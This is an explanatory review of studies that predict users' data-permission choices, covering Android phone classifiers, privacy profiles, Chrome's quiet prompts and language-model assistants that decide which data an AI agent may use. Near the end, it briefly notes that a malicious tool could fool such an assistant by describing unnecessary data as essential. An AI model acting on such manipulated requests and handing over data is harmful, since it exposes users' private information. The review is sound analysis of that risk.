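According to the paper's summary, the new system matched people's preferences 95% of the time and cut errors by 75%. Those figures come from a version that the researchers later ran on a computer, using the collected answers. The classifier on the phones had a median accuracy of 90%, compared with 80% for ask on first use, so it cut errors by half. The researchers attribute the gap between the two versions to how the phone version handled its initial training, and they expect that it can be fixed. They calculated the phone version's accuracy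 from 640 test answers given by 31 people, or about 21 each, so a single answer changes one person's accuracy by about five percentage points.

The classifier was also much better at recognising requests people would allow than ones they would refuse. The researchers measured this with the F-score, which runs from 0 to 1. For refusals, a high score requires catching most of the requests people would refuse while rarely refusing ones they would allow. The score for grants rose from 0.73 under ask on first use to 0.83 with the classifier on the phone. The score for refusals rose only from 0.45 to 0.50, and most of the classifier's remaining errors were wrong grants. Someone who mainly wants a phone to block the requests they would refuse would have gained much less than the overall accuracy suggests.

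The prompts took little of people's attention. Most participants saw only the 12 training prompts, and four saw one more because the classifier's confidence was low. Under ask-on-first-use, the median participant would have seen 15. These counts exclude questions the researchers asked only to test the system. Few participants found the prompts annoying.

Interviews after the study revealed a different problem with ask on first use. Nearly a third of participants hadn't known that their answer to an ordinary Android prompt also applied to later requests. Some thought it covered only that session or that one request. They may have agreed to a single use of their location without realising that they were also allowing later uses.

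### How people reviewed its decisions

The phones had a permission manager that showed users which requests the system had recently allowed or refused. For each app and permission, users could choose to allow access always, only while they were using the app, or never. *Turtle Guard* (Tsai, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2017) reports a 580-person study of an earlier version. People who used it were significantly better than users of Android's own settings at understanding and controlling when apps could get their data.

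Choices users made in the manager were standing rules that overrode the classifier. The classifier didn't learn from them because the researchers couldn't tell what circumstances the user had in mind. If someone stopped a game from reading their location in the background, the phone would block those requests, but the classifier's decisions about other games wouldn't change. Users therefore had to correct each app separately.

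Fifteen of the 37 participants opened the manager during the week, and together they made 169 changes. Only six people made any setting stricter. People who gave apps more access mostly did so to get a feature working, and those who gave less usually thought the data was sensitive. At the end, the researchers asked participants to limit a familiar app's location access to times when they were using it. All but two managed it, even though more than half had not opened the manager during the week.

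It is hard to say whether the others were satisfied or just unaware of what the phone was doing. The researchers had mentioned the manager only briefly, to avoid influencing people. The classifier refused more than 2,000 requests per person per day, far too many for anyone to check one by one. People also didn't connect problems with the permission system. When an app crashed, most restarted the app and then the phone, and few thought of opening the manager. A wrong refusal could therefore look like an ordinary app fault, and a wrong grant would usually have no visible effect.

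Crashes seem to have been uncommon. Nearly all the errors that apps reported after a refusal came from two phones, and the other phones averaged about three a day. Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues later wrote in *Contextual Permission Models for Better Privacy Protection* that refusals hadn't led to crashes or lost functions. That slightly overstates the result, though the fake data clearly prevented a lot of trouble.

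### How well the findings hold up

In all these studies, "accuracy" means agreement with what someone said when asked. In the first two, refusing had no consequences, so people could object to an access that they would have accepted if refusing meant losing a feature. The third study came closer to real choices, but fake data softened the consequences of refusing, and a week may be too short to discover what a refusal breaks. Reassuringly, people refused slightly more as that week went on, 26% of requests in the test phase against 20% during training. If refusals had caused much trouble, we would expect the rate to have fallen.

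The samples were small and the phones are now old. The first study used Android 4.1, the second Android 5.1 and the third Android 6. More than half of the questions in the second study concerned access to information about nearby wifi networks, and another 17% concerned reading text messages, which Google now restricts. The third study also lost many participants to technical faults, including 14 of the 20 people in its pilot.

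A later study by a different group supports the criticism of ask on first use, but not the emphasis on visibility. In *Effect of User Expectation on Mobile App Privacy*, Mendes, Brandão and colleagues lent Android 9 phones to 93 people in Portugal in 2020 and 2021 and collected 65,261 permission decisions, which the phones acted on. In 15% of cases, people refused a request that Android would have allowed based on their agreement to an earlier one. They allowed 68% of requests from visible apps and 62% from hidden ones, a much smaller gap than in the first study.

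Whether people expected a request mattered far more. They allowed 92% of the requests they expected and 38% of those they didn't. Visibility may affect decisions mainly by changing what people expect, since they expected about 60% of requests from visible apps and 34% from hidden ones. But participants reported their expectations and decisions in the same prompt, so the caveat about hindsight in Cao and colleagues' study applies here too. Most participants were students, and more than half worked or studied in computing.

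A phone that has to predict the user's answer can directly observe whether an app is visible, but not what the user expects. Mendes and colleagues suggest modelling expectation as a next step but didn't attempt it. An AI agent would have the same problem, and because it often works with nothing on the screen, it may lack even the weaker signal of visibility.

Relying on visibility also gives developers a reason to manipulate the system. An app could wait until the phone's owner opens it, collect the data then and use it for something else later. In the second study, Wijesekera and colleagues tried every combination of the inputs an app could control, using values from their data, and found no conclusive evidence that this would get past the classifier. They call the check preliminary. It also couldn't cover misuse after a legitimate request, because the classifier evaluates only the moment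 of access, not what the app later does with the data.

Android adopted the distinction between visible and hidden apps but not the prediction. Android 10's option to allow location only while an app is in use followed the research on visibility, according to Mendes and colleagues. The option can't learn that someone minds a hidden request from a game but not from a weather app. But the user chooses it knowingly for each app, so the phone doesn't have to predict what the user wants.

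## Predicting permissions from other people's choices on Android and in Chrome

Wijesekera and colleagues' classifier started with a model of other people's answers, then needed 12 answers from the phone's owner. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to use at most five, by working out which type of user the owner was. Google's Chrome browser later used other people's choices on a far larger scale, but its prediction affects only how prominently a request appears.

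### How privacy profiles work

A privacy profile is a set of permission choices typical of a group of like-minded people. In *Reconciling Mobile App Privacy and Usability on Smartphones*, Liu, Lin and Sadeh (2013) tested whether phones could instead ship with one set of defaults that suited nearly everyone. Their data came from 4.8 million people, mainly in mainland China, who used the Android app LBE Privacy Guard to control 12 permissions for each of their apps. They analyzed about 239,000 users who had at least 20 apps and had chosen "deny" or "ask" at least once. For the 100 most popular apps, at least 80% of these users agreed on a setting for only 64% of the combinations of app and permission, so no single set of defaults would have suited nearly everyone.

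A larger Carnegie Mellon team then built profiles into an assistant for Android phones. An early draft of their study, *To Deny, or Not to Deny* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016), explains the method. They first gave 84 people a permission manager for two weeks. In the second week, a daily message told each person how often their apps had used a permission such as location, and sometimes why. The researchers used these messages, called privacy nudges, because people who don't know what their apps collect may leave settings alone that they would otherwise change. They then built the assistant in four steps:

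1. Describe each person's choices as a grid, with a cell for each combination of app category, permission and purpose. A cell runs from −1 (always deny) to 1 (always allow), and an algorithm estimates the cells for which there is no data.
2. Group people with similar grids. This produced seven profiles.
3. Place a new user in a profile with at most five yes-or-no questions. A decision tree picks the questions that best separate the profiles and skips those that don't apply. For example, it asks about location for advertising only if the user has an app that uses location for that.
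4. Predict the user's settings from the profile and from each app's category, permissions and purposes, then recommend what to deny.

In tests on data from the 84 people, adding the profiles raised the F-score of the predictions from 0.74 to 0.90. But 67 of the 84 fell into one generally permissive profile, much like the Defaulters in Wijesekera and colleagues' second study. Another profile contained just two people, who denied most requests, and the remaining 15 were spread across the other five profiles.

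The researchers checked whether 84 people were enough by applying their method to an older survey of 725. Training on about 80 people from that survey worked almost as well as training on 400. That supports the method as a whole, but a profile based on two people is still a weak guide to what a third person would want. The 84 were also unusual. All had unlocked their phones to gain full control of the software, 78 were men, and their median age was 23.

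### An assistant that recommends and a user who confirms

In the final study, *Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016), 72 people used their own Android phones. Of these, 49 had the assistant and 23 did not, according to the university's news report, *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016). After the questions, the assistant listed the apps it recommended denying access to, grouped by permission, with an explanation available for each. Users could accept the whole list, switch individual apps back to "allow", or reject everything. The assistant changed nothing until they confirmed.

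People adopted 78.7% of the recommendations. When daily nudges then prompted them to review their settings, they changed only 5.1% of the ones they had adopted. This suggests that most recommendations were at least acceptable, but neither figure measures accuracy as strictly as a comparison with independent answers would. A user who sees a ready-made list and an easy way to accept it may approve settings they wouldn't have chosen. The nudges were also better at exposing wrong grants than wrong refusals. They showed people how much data their apps were collecting, which is a reason to deny more access, but the adopted recommendations were already denials.

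The draft gives a better idea of what the assistant missed. Of the 29 people who had the assistant, 13 received no recommendations, either because their answers were permissive or because they had none of the apps that their profile would deny. The other 16 accepted 123 recommended denials. On the same day, the group denied another 85 permissions that the assistant hadn't recommended denying, so its recommendations accounted for only about 60% of that day's denials. People who turned down recommendations mostly said that a denial would restrict or break an app.

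The assistant saved effort. One participant said it replaced "10-20 clicks through menus" with one. It is less clear whether people ended up happier with their settings. Spice reports that participants with the assistant were more comfortable with their settings than those without it, but the smaller sample in the draft showed no statistically significant difference at the end.

### More questions for fewer mistakes

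A system can place a user in a profile by asking five questions, but people in the same profile don't agree about everything. Where they disagree, the system can either follow the majority or ask the user. Smullen, Feng and colleagues (2020) measured this trade-off in *The Best of Both Worlds* with a survey of 994 Android users in the United States. Participants said whether they would let each of six apps use their contacts, calendar and location. They answered first with no purpose given, then for three purposes: making the app work, advertising, and other or unspecified uses.

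The profiles made a recommendation only where at least 80% of their members agreed, and otherwise left the question to the user. Raising the threshold to 90% improved accuracy by about five percentage points and added about three questions. Lowering it to 70% had the opposite effect.

The researchers then simulated a phone with 36 apps. The table gives the best accuracy they found for different limits on the total number of questions.

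| Limit on questions | Separate settings for each purpose | One setting for all purposes |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | 78% | Not possible |
| About 40 | 83% | 80% |
| About 50 | 85% | 83% |

Assigning a profile takes only about two to seven of these questions, so most come afterward. Asking about every combination of app, permission and purpose would take 324 questions, far more than 30. But 78% accuracy would leave about 70 of those 324 settings wrong. The percentages also slightly overstate the accuracy of the predictions, because Smullen and colleagues counted every question passed to the user as a correct prediction.

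Having a separate setting for each purpose triples the number of settings, but the system can ask fewer questions because people in the same profile agree with each other more often when they know what the data is for. When the survey gave no purpose, people answered much as they did when the app needed the data to work. Someone may therefore approve a prompt that leaves out the purpose, even if they would refuse to share the same data for advertising.

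These are stated preferences about hypothetical choices, and the 36-app results assume that accuracy stays the same as with six apps. The predictions also need personal information, including age, education, the size of the participant's city, and marital status, which was a surprisingly strong predictor. Smullen and colleagues acknowledge that people might not want to disclose this information in return for help with their privacy settings.

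Wu and colleagues later used a related technique, collaborative filtering, to predict which data people would let AI agents use.

### What Chrome's prompts interrupted

A website needs the user's permission to send notifications, which can arrive even when the site isn't open. In March 2020, notification requests made up 74% of all the permission prompts Chrome users saw. *Shhh...be quiet!* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021) examined more than 800 million responses from over 300 million copies of Chrome. Users granted 10% of the requests on desktop and 21% on Android.

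Desktop users could ignore the prompt and keep reading, but on Android it blocked the page until the user tapped "Allow" or "Block". The average Android user denied 54% of requests and ignored 3%, while the average desktop user denied 15% and ignored 36%. Some websites also disguised the request as a chat window or withheld their content until the visitor agreed.

The Google researchers designed a quieter prompt. On a desktop it was a crossed-out bell in the address bar, and on Android it was a small bar that left the page usable. Both showed that Chrome had blocked notifications, and the site got permission to send them only if the user clicked or tapped to allow them.

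When the team used the new designs for every request in a test version of Chrome, the designs they eventually chose cut grants by 79% on desktop and 89% on Android. Some of the lost grants may have been careless taps to get past the old prompt, but most probably weren't, so a quiet prompt evidently stops many people from accepting requests they would have wanted to accept. Chrome therefore needed to predict who would refuse.

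### From a list of sites to a model on the device

The first version used simple rules. Chrome collected data from users who had agreed to share it, and put a site on a list if it was in the top 5% for refusals and more than 49% of those who clicked "Allow" or "Block" chose "Block", as long as this persisted over time. Most visitors to these sites saw the quiet prompt, including any who would have welcomed the notifications. The other 30% got the ordinary prompt, so that Chrome could tell if a site had improved and take it off the list.

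The other rule used the person's own behaviour. If they refused three prompts in a row within 28 days, on any sites, Chrome switched to quiet prompts for all sites. Users could also choose quiet prompts in the settings.

Bilogrevic and colleagues tested these rules for ten days in March 2020 on more than 40 million copies of Chrome, half of which kept the old prompts. The table shows each response as a share of the prompts the average user saw.

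| Response | Desktop, old prompts | Desktop, new rules | Android, old prompts | Android, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 10% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| Denied | 14.5% | 11.5% | 56.1% | 38.5% |
| Ignored | 39.6% | 44.4% | 4% | 20% |

With quiet prompts on Android, many people who would have tapped "Block" could ignore the request. The number of grants hardly fell, because the quiet prompts mostly went to people who rarely granted requests and sites that rarely received grants.

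But the rules missed most unwanted prompts. The site list affected only 1–3% of notification requests, and the three-refusals rule applied to just 14% of desktop users. Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Interrupt Me*, describe the model that replaced the second rule and also covers requests for location. Google trains it on data from users who share their browsing activity, then sends it to each device, where it makes its predictions. It uses:

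- whether the site wants to send notifications or see the user's location;
- how often the user granted, denied, dismissed or ignored ordinary prompts in the past 28 days, both overall and for this permission;
- how many such prompts the user saw in that time;
- whether the user clicked or typed in the five seconds before the request;
- whether the device is a computer or a phone.

Chrome checks the site list first, then the user's own setting. It consults the model only if the user has seen at least four ordinary prompts in the past 28 days. If the model predicts the user is very unlikely to agree, Chrome shows the quiet prompt, by then a small label near the address bar reading "Notifications blocked". Sites on the list get only an icon.

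If a model like this quieted every request, the user would give few new answers, and the old refusals would keep justifying more quiet prompts. Chrome avoids this by showing the ordinary prompt for 15–30% of the requests that the model could quiet. Old prompts also drop out of the 28-day count, and when fewer than four remain, Chrome stops using the model until the user has seen more prompts.

### How often the model was wrong

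In June 2023, Chrome ran the model on 43% of notification requests on desktop computers and quieted 96% of those, or about 41% of all notification requests. For location requests, the figures were 24% and 81%. Users allowed about 1% of the quieted requests, which Harbach and colleagues report as 99% precision.

That figure makes the model look better than it is, because people can't allow a request they haven't seen. In a March 2023 survey of 13,109 desktop users, shown a few seconds after a quiet prompt, 51% said they hadn't noticed the prompt. Google had trained the model to be right at least 95% of the time about ordinary prompts, which suggests that people would have allowed up to 5% of the quieted requests if Chrome had shown them normally. In the survey, 25% said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request. The true error rate is probably much closer to 5%, because that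 estimate is based on how people responded to prompts they could easily see. The survey is weaker evidence, since only about 1.3% of those invited accepted, and they could say they would allow a request without having to receive notifications.

The model doesn't use the website's identity (the recipient, in the terms of contextual integrity). Even people who often refused requests elsewhere were more likely to grant them on a sample of 15 popular sites, including news and social media. Someone who turns down every shop and newspaper may still want alerts from a messaging site, but the model's prediction would be based mainly on their past refusals. Harbach and colleagues suggest adding each site's typical grant rate as an input.

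Most respondents (84%) found the feature at least moderately helpful, while 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it. Those who explained their unease most often said they wanted more control. Only 40% could pick a useful first step for allowing a quieted request, and 32% said they wouldn't know what to do. Google planned to replace "Notifications blocked" with "Use notifications?" to make it clearer that the user still had a choice.

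### Recommending, quieting and granting

A prediction that is wrong 5% of the time can be a nuisance or a serious problem, depending on what the system does with it.

| Use of the prediction | If the user does nothing | Likely harm from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a setting, as in Liu and colleagues' assistant | The setting stays as it was | The user accepts bad advice without checking it |
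| Quieting a request, as in Chrome | The site gets no access | The user misses something they wanted |
| Granting or refusing, as on Wijesekera and colleagues' phones | The prediction takes effect | An app gets data the user would have withheld, or stops working properly |

Chrome's prediction errors do little harm because its model can't give a website access that the user hasn't approved. If the model wrongly predicts a refusal, the site still doesn't have access, but the page usually works and the user can click the label. If the model fails to predict a refusal, the user sees the prompt they would have seen anyway. A phone that grants location access on a wrong prediction, however, gives an app access without the user's approval.

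The assistant also needs the user's agreement, but it requires more attention than Chrome's design. Its recommendations are only as safe as the user's review of them, and people may be tempted to accept everything on a long list. Chrome's design still works when people pay no attention, and they ignored about 99% of the quiet prompts.

In at least one case, Google went beyond quieting prompts and revoked permissions that users had already granted. In December 2022, it did this for the 30 sites with the most disruptive notifications on desktop and another 30 on mobile. Harbach and colleagues justify the revocations on the grounds that the original prompts hadn't adequately warned people.

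Quieting a request is also low-risk only when the user can do without what it asks for. A booking agent could ask quietly for a frequent-flyer number and buy the ticket without it if nobody answered. If it asked quietly for the passport number on an international flight, the booking would stop until the traveller noticed, and by then the fare might have gone up.

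## A permission assistant that predicts which data an AI agent may use

Wu and colleagues proposed a permission assistant that would answer an AI agent's requests on the user's behalf. It would learn from which data a person has let an agent use, predict their answer to the next request, and allow or refuse that request. To see whether this could work, they surveyed people about such requests and built a predictor from the answers. They call it a proof of concept, and no participant used a working agent.

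### How the survey worked

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and discarded two invalid responses. The questionnaire asked people to imagine living in 2049 and training MIRA, a personal assistant that would learn their preferences and then manage permissions for them. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) reprints part of the questionnaire.

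Each participant answered five questions about which tools and data a task would need, and 20 about permissions. Each permission question described a task and listed the data each tool requested. For example, to schedule a rent payment, a banking tool requested the payment note and the account number, email and password. For each item, participants answered yes or no, and chose whether to make that answer permanent ("always" or "never") or have MIRA ask again next time.

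The 65 tasks in the pool covered eight domains, 21 tools and 142 types of data. A language model drafted them from lists of what each tool does and needs, and three of the researchers removed the duplicates. The same lists determined which data counted as necessary. In five of each person's 20 permission questions, the researchers planted data that the task didn't need. Every permission question included a warning that MIRA or the tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data. The survey opened with questions about privacy because the researchers hoped this would make people answer as carefully as they would when training a real assistant.

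### What people were willing to share

The table covers only necessary data. The last column combines both "ask me next time" answers and is calculated from the other two.

| Domain | Always share | Never share | Ask me next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | 41.5% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% | 43.4% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% | 49.1% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% | 53.5% |
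| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% | 55.8% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% | 60.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% | 61.5% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 60.9% |
| All | 33.8% | 10.7% | 55.5% |

Participants were two and a half times as likely to choose "always" for entertainment as for finance. Answers also varied within domains. For travel, participants chose "always" for 44% of requests for calendar data but 18% of requests for data in cloud storage, which in these tasks held passport scans and visa records. A permission system based only on the task's domain would miss that difference.

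Participants also named the three domains where they cared most about privacy. Those who named travel chose "always" for only 20% of travel requests, but they also chose "never" less often than other participants, for about 4%. They wanted MIRA to ask again about the remaining 76%. Their concern seems to have made them want to decide each time rather than refuse permanently.

Wu and colleagues then compared the answers with their lists of necessary data. Nobody shared exactly what the tasks needed, and only 18.7% of participants got at least 90% of the items right. Sharing too much was the more common mistake, and 90% of participants shared unnecessary data in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. They were more careful with sensitive data and sometimes withheld what a task required. They refused 46% of requests for a Social Security number and 65% of those for a child's name. Some of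 these refusals need not stop the task, because the agent could use a made-up name instead.

Participants' own ideas about what a task needed made a large difference. In the next table, "shared" includes both "yes" answers.

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and still shared it 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. Wu and colleagues conclude that many users believe an agent even when it is wrong. But the participants decided for themselves which data was necessary, so they may have made the mistake without the agent's influence. In either case, a prompt gives little protection to someone who misjudges what the task needs.

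The planted data also changed how people used the permanent answers. The share of participants who chose "never" at least once rose from 68% to 79%, and the share who chose "always" at least once fell from 83% to 74%. Wu and colleagues think an agent's mistakes make people warier. The rise in "never" is weak evidence for this, since there was more data worth refusing. The fall in "always" is better evidence because only a quarter of the questions contained planted data, although people may still have had fewer chances to choose it.

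### Whether the answers were regular enough to predict

A predictor needs people to choose consistently, or at least similarly to other people. In entertainment and in the smart home, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything within the domain. In shopping, finance and travel, only 32–44% did.

The evidence that people resemble each other is weaker. Among pairs of participants who answered the same questions, 70% had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types. But participants approved most requests, from 73% for a tax tool to over 98% for Apple Music. Two people who each approved 80% of requests at random would give the same answer about two thirds of the time. Much of the similarity could therefore come from a shared tendency to say yes, which is little help in predicting who will refuse what.

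### How the predictor works

Wu and colleagues combined two methods, one that relies on the user's own decisions and one that also draws on other people's.

To learn from the user's own decisions, they used in-context learning, in which a language model, here OpenAI's o3-mini, picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without retraining. The prompt contained the user's age range, education and gender, how they used AI and how much they trusted it, and how much they valued privacy. It also listed their past decisions, each with the task, the tool, the type of data and the answer. Given a new request, the model replied with "allow" or "deny" and a confidence score. This approach is attractive for agents mainly because a language model can respond to a type of data that it has no examples of. Wijesekera and colleagues' phone classifier had to deal with only a short, fixed list of permissions.

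The assistant learns from other people's decisions through collaborative filtering, the method that many shops and streaming services use for recommendations. It starts with a grid with a row for each user and a column for each request. Each cell records whether that user allowed or refused that request, and most cells are empty. Suppose two travellers both let a booking tool have their dates and both refused to give it their Social Security number. If one of them also refused to open their calendar, the other is more likely to refuse too.

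The software, called LightGCN, fills the empty cells in three steps:

1. It gives every user and every request a list of numbers, called a vector.
2. It repeatedly averages each user's vector with those of the requests they have answered, and each request's vector with those of the users who answered it. During training, it adjusts the numbers to fit the known answers. People who answer alike end up with similar vectors.
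3. It scores an unanswered request by multiplying the user's vector and the request's vector number by number and adding the results. If the score is above a threshold, it predicts "allow".

For example, a user with the vector (0.9, 0.2) and a request with the vector (0.8, −0.5) would get a score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.62. (These numbers are invented, and real vectors are much longer.) Wu and colleagues set the threshold so that the method misclassified allowed and refused requests at the same rate.

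Collaborative filtering can't make predictions about a type of data that nobody has been asked about. In the combined predictor, the language model therefore makes the final decision, with the collaborative filtering results added to its prompt as recommendations. For example, a recommendation might be that this user would deny the tax tool their Social Security number for a task involving last year's tax filing. The researchers included only predictions from the range of scores where both error rates were below 5%, which covered 35% of requests. Including less certain predictions made the combined predictor worse, probably because the language model tended to follow recommendations even when they were wrong.

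### How often it was right

For the test, Wu and colleagues kept only the "always" and "never" answers from the 181 people who had given such answers for at least five tasks. That left 7,563 decisions, 5,244 to allow the request and 2,319 to refuse it. They divided the questions into five parts and predicted the answers in each part from those in the other four.

The table shows the accuracy of each method when it decided every request and when it decided only those it was confident about.

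| Method | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy when confident | Coverage when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the user's own decisions | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Both combined | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Combining the language model with collaborative filtering added less than one percentage point to the language model's accuracy. Among confident predictions, collaborative filtering alone was slightly more accurate than the combination and covered slightly more requests. The language model might still help with new types of data, but this test doesn't show how well it handles them. Collaborative filtering made a prediction for every request, so few if any can have been completely new to it.

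Out of 1,000 requests in the same proportions as the test data, users would allow 693 and refuse 307. At the error rates measured at full coverage, the combined predictor would wrongly grant about 47 of the 307 (15.2%) and wrongly refuse about 103 of the 693 (14.8%). It would get the other 850 right.

The predictor's grants are more reliable than its refusals. It allows 637 of the 1,000 requests, and about 7% of those grants are wrong. It refuses the other 363, and 28% of those refusals are wrong. But the agent still gets about one in seven of the items that users didn't want to share.

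An assistant that allowed everything would be right 69% of the time, because people allowed 69% of the requests in the test. That is the baseline for judging the predictor's accuracy, especially for new users. The next table applies the study's error rates to the same 1,000 requests, with different amounts of history in the prompt. History is measured in tasks, and each task usually involves several decisions.

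| Past tasks in the prompt | Accuracy | Wrong grants | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 94 | 238 |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 78 | 145 |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 65 | 114 |
| 3–12 | 83.7% | 57 | 106 |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 47 | 103 |
| Allow everything | 69.3% | 307 | 0 |

With no history, the predictor had only the user's description of themselves to work from, and it was less accurate than allowing everything. It would still be safer, with 94 wrong grants instead of 307, but it would block about a third of what the user wanted to allow. A few past tasks reduced both kinds of error, especially wrong refusals, which fell from 238 to 145. More history reduced both further, but by smaller amounts.

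Acting only on confident predictions reduces errors but leaves most decisions to the user. Out of 1,000 requests, the combined predictor would decide 259, get about 15 of those wrong and pass 741 to the user. At that rate, an agent that needed eight items of data to book a flight would still ask the user for about six.

### The people and data it got wrong

The predictor's accuracy varied widely between users. It was right every time for 12.7% of them and more than 90% of the time for 35.4%. Its accuracy averaged 69.7% for the fifth of users it predicted least accurately.

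The predictor scored only 49% for one person, who generally shared data for travel, health and the smart home but refused it for shopping, finance and social life. Wu and colleagues suspect that the prompt contained mostly one kind of decision and that the model applied it to the other domains. Like the phone classifier, the predictor did best with people who gave much the same answer everywhere and so least need a system that takes context into account.

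More history might improve predictions for people whose decisions are harder to predict. The best-predicted fifth of people had an average of 11.7 past tasks in their prompts, compared with 9.4 for the worst-predicted fifth. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they used or trusted AI, or in how much they said they valued privacy. A system therefore couldn't use those answers to identify in advance whose decisions it will predict badly.

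Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of data. The predictor was always right about fitness goals and hobbies, which nearly everyone shares, but was right only 59% of the time about payment details. Most errors with sensitive data were wrong refusals. The predictor refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that people would have allowed, and two thirds of such requests for a driver's licence number. This protects the user's data, but the agent can't book the flight without payment details. The user would have to step in, though they would probably have wanted to check the price then anyway.

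Wrong grants were more common in social life, where the predictor granted 23.3% of the requests that people would have refused. These tasks involved text messages, Instagram and Tinder, so a wrong grant could be embarrassing even if it cost no money.

Wu and colleagues say the predictor did better in domains where people answered consistently. That fits the results for entertainment and finance, but not for the smart home, where people were very consistent and accuracy was the lowest of any domain, at 80.1%. The only tool in that domain was a lighting control, so there may have been too few examples to learn from.

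### What the test left out

The accuracy figures exclude every answer in which someone asked MIRA to check with them again. Such answers made up over half of those about necessary data. The figures also exclude 22 people who gave permanent answers for fewer than five tasks, and who may have been the most eager to keep deciding for themselves. The 85.1% accuracy therefore applies only to permanent answers from people who gave them for at least five tasks.

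Leaving out these answers makes some sense, because the purpose was to automate decisions and only "always" and "never" clearly authorise that. But a working assistant would receive all the requests, and this one can predict only "allow" or "deny", not that the user wants to be asked. A low confidence score isn't a substitute, because a user may be certain to approve a payment and still want to see it first.

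If an assistant followed those answers, it would have much less to decide. By a rough calculation from the survey's overall percentages, people would want to be asked about 555 of 1,000 requests, leaving 445 to automate. If the predictor acted only when confident, at the same coverage as in the test, it would decide about 115 of those.

The answers may also differ from what people would do with a real agent. No booking failed because of a refusal, and in the phone studies, people refused far fewer requests once they could lose a feature by refusing. The opening questions about privacy probably made people more cautious too. But no real data, such as a passport number, was at risk, which could have made people more willing to share. It is hard to say which effect was stronger.

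Matching what users choose is also a different aim from sharing only what the task needs. If someone habitually gives tools data they don't need, a predictor that does the same scores well. One that withheld the data would protect the person better, but the test would count that as a wrong refusal. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) gives a reason not to treat the user's first answer as final. It compared people's decisions about access requests with a language model's and showed them the model's reasoning. Where the two disagreed, people said they preferred the model's choice between 27% and 64% of the time, depending on the task. Some may have deferred to a plausible explanation, but others had probably answered carelessly at first.

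Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that an assistant has to learn a new user's preferences before it can help much, that those preferences can change, and that some situations may be impossible to predict. Unclear instructions can also mislead the language model. They recommend leaving uncertain cases to the user and letting people revoke permissions and correct the assistant. They also suggest setting different confidence thresholds for different users or domains, and making no predictions for data on which people disagree widely. They did not test any of these controls with users.

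The paper also assumes that outside tools may be malicious, but its accuracy test included no attacks. Once the system has identified the type of data requested, collaborative filtering uses only that type, so it should be fairly hard to fool with clever wording. The language model reads the request as text, so a tool could try to fool it by describing an unnecessary item as essential.

### What later studies add

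Flemings and Annavaram reused the survey, keeping all four possible answers. They sampled 200 participants and ten answers from each, then asked language models to predict those answers from what the person had said about their experience with AI and their attitudes to privacy. They gave the models none of the person's past decisions. Flemings and Annavaram report that Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the right answer 42.7% of the time. Choosing the most common answer to each question would have been right 54% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the most common answers came from the whole survey, including the people being predicted. But Wu and colleagues also found that, for new users, a simple rule did better than a language model working from a personal description.

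A more capable model may not fix this, because larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference across the five surveys that Flemings and Annavaram used. People's stated privacy attitudes often predicted their choices less well than their experience with AI did. An assistant probably has to see some actual decisions before it can predict the next one.

How it should use those decisions is less clear. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, argue that simply listing them in a prompt gives unreliable results that the user can't check. Their system, ARIEL, decides a request only if an earlier decision implies the answer:

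1. A language model uses the person's past decisions to rank types of data by sensitivity and recipients by how much the person trusts them. It also ranks senders and the conditions for sharing.
2. For a new request, ARIEL finds past requests that are the same or differ in only one of these respects.
3. If the person allowed a request that ranked at least as high in sensitivity, or its equivalent for the other rankings, that counts as a vote to allow the new one. If they refused one that ranked no higher, that counts as a vote to refuse.
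4. The majority decides. If there is a tie or no votes, ARIEL asks the user.

For example, someone who let a bank have their full Social Security number to open an account would presumably let it have part of the number for the same purpose. The user can trace the decision back to that earlier answer. Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two older surveys, about smart speakers and student records, with 60 past decisions per person. In its best result, with GPT-5 on the student records, ARIEL had an F-score of about 0.85 for requests that people would allow, compared with about 0.74 for a prompt that listed the same decisions and let the model say it was unsure. These scores leave out requests that a method declined to decide, so they have to be read alongside the share of requests it decided.

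The rule can fail when the data isn't needed. A traveller who gives an airline their passport number for an international flight hasn't agreed to tell it their hobbies. Hobbies are less sensitive than a passport number, so ARIEL could treat the earlier approval as a reason to share them if the rest of the request was the same.

Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tried turning the history into a short written profile that a user could read and edit, in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*. Their system, Narriva, writes five versions of the profile and tests how well each one reproduces the person's past answers. It then rewrites the best version to correct its mistakes, for up to three rounds. On the smart-speaker survey, the profiles predicted up to 87% of answers, about as well as a list of every past answer, while using roughly a twentieth of the text. But the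 system had more than 100 past answers per person from that survey, all to questions of the same form, and Fawaz and colleagues left out the neutral ones, whereas an agent's early requests would be fewer and more varied.

A readable profile could give people some control over what the assistant has inferred. If the profile included "shares travel documents freely", a user who had only approved sharing them for one visa application could correct it. Fawaz and colleagues measured how well the profiles predict, but they did not measure whether people would notice such a mistake.

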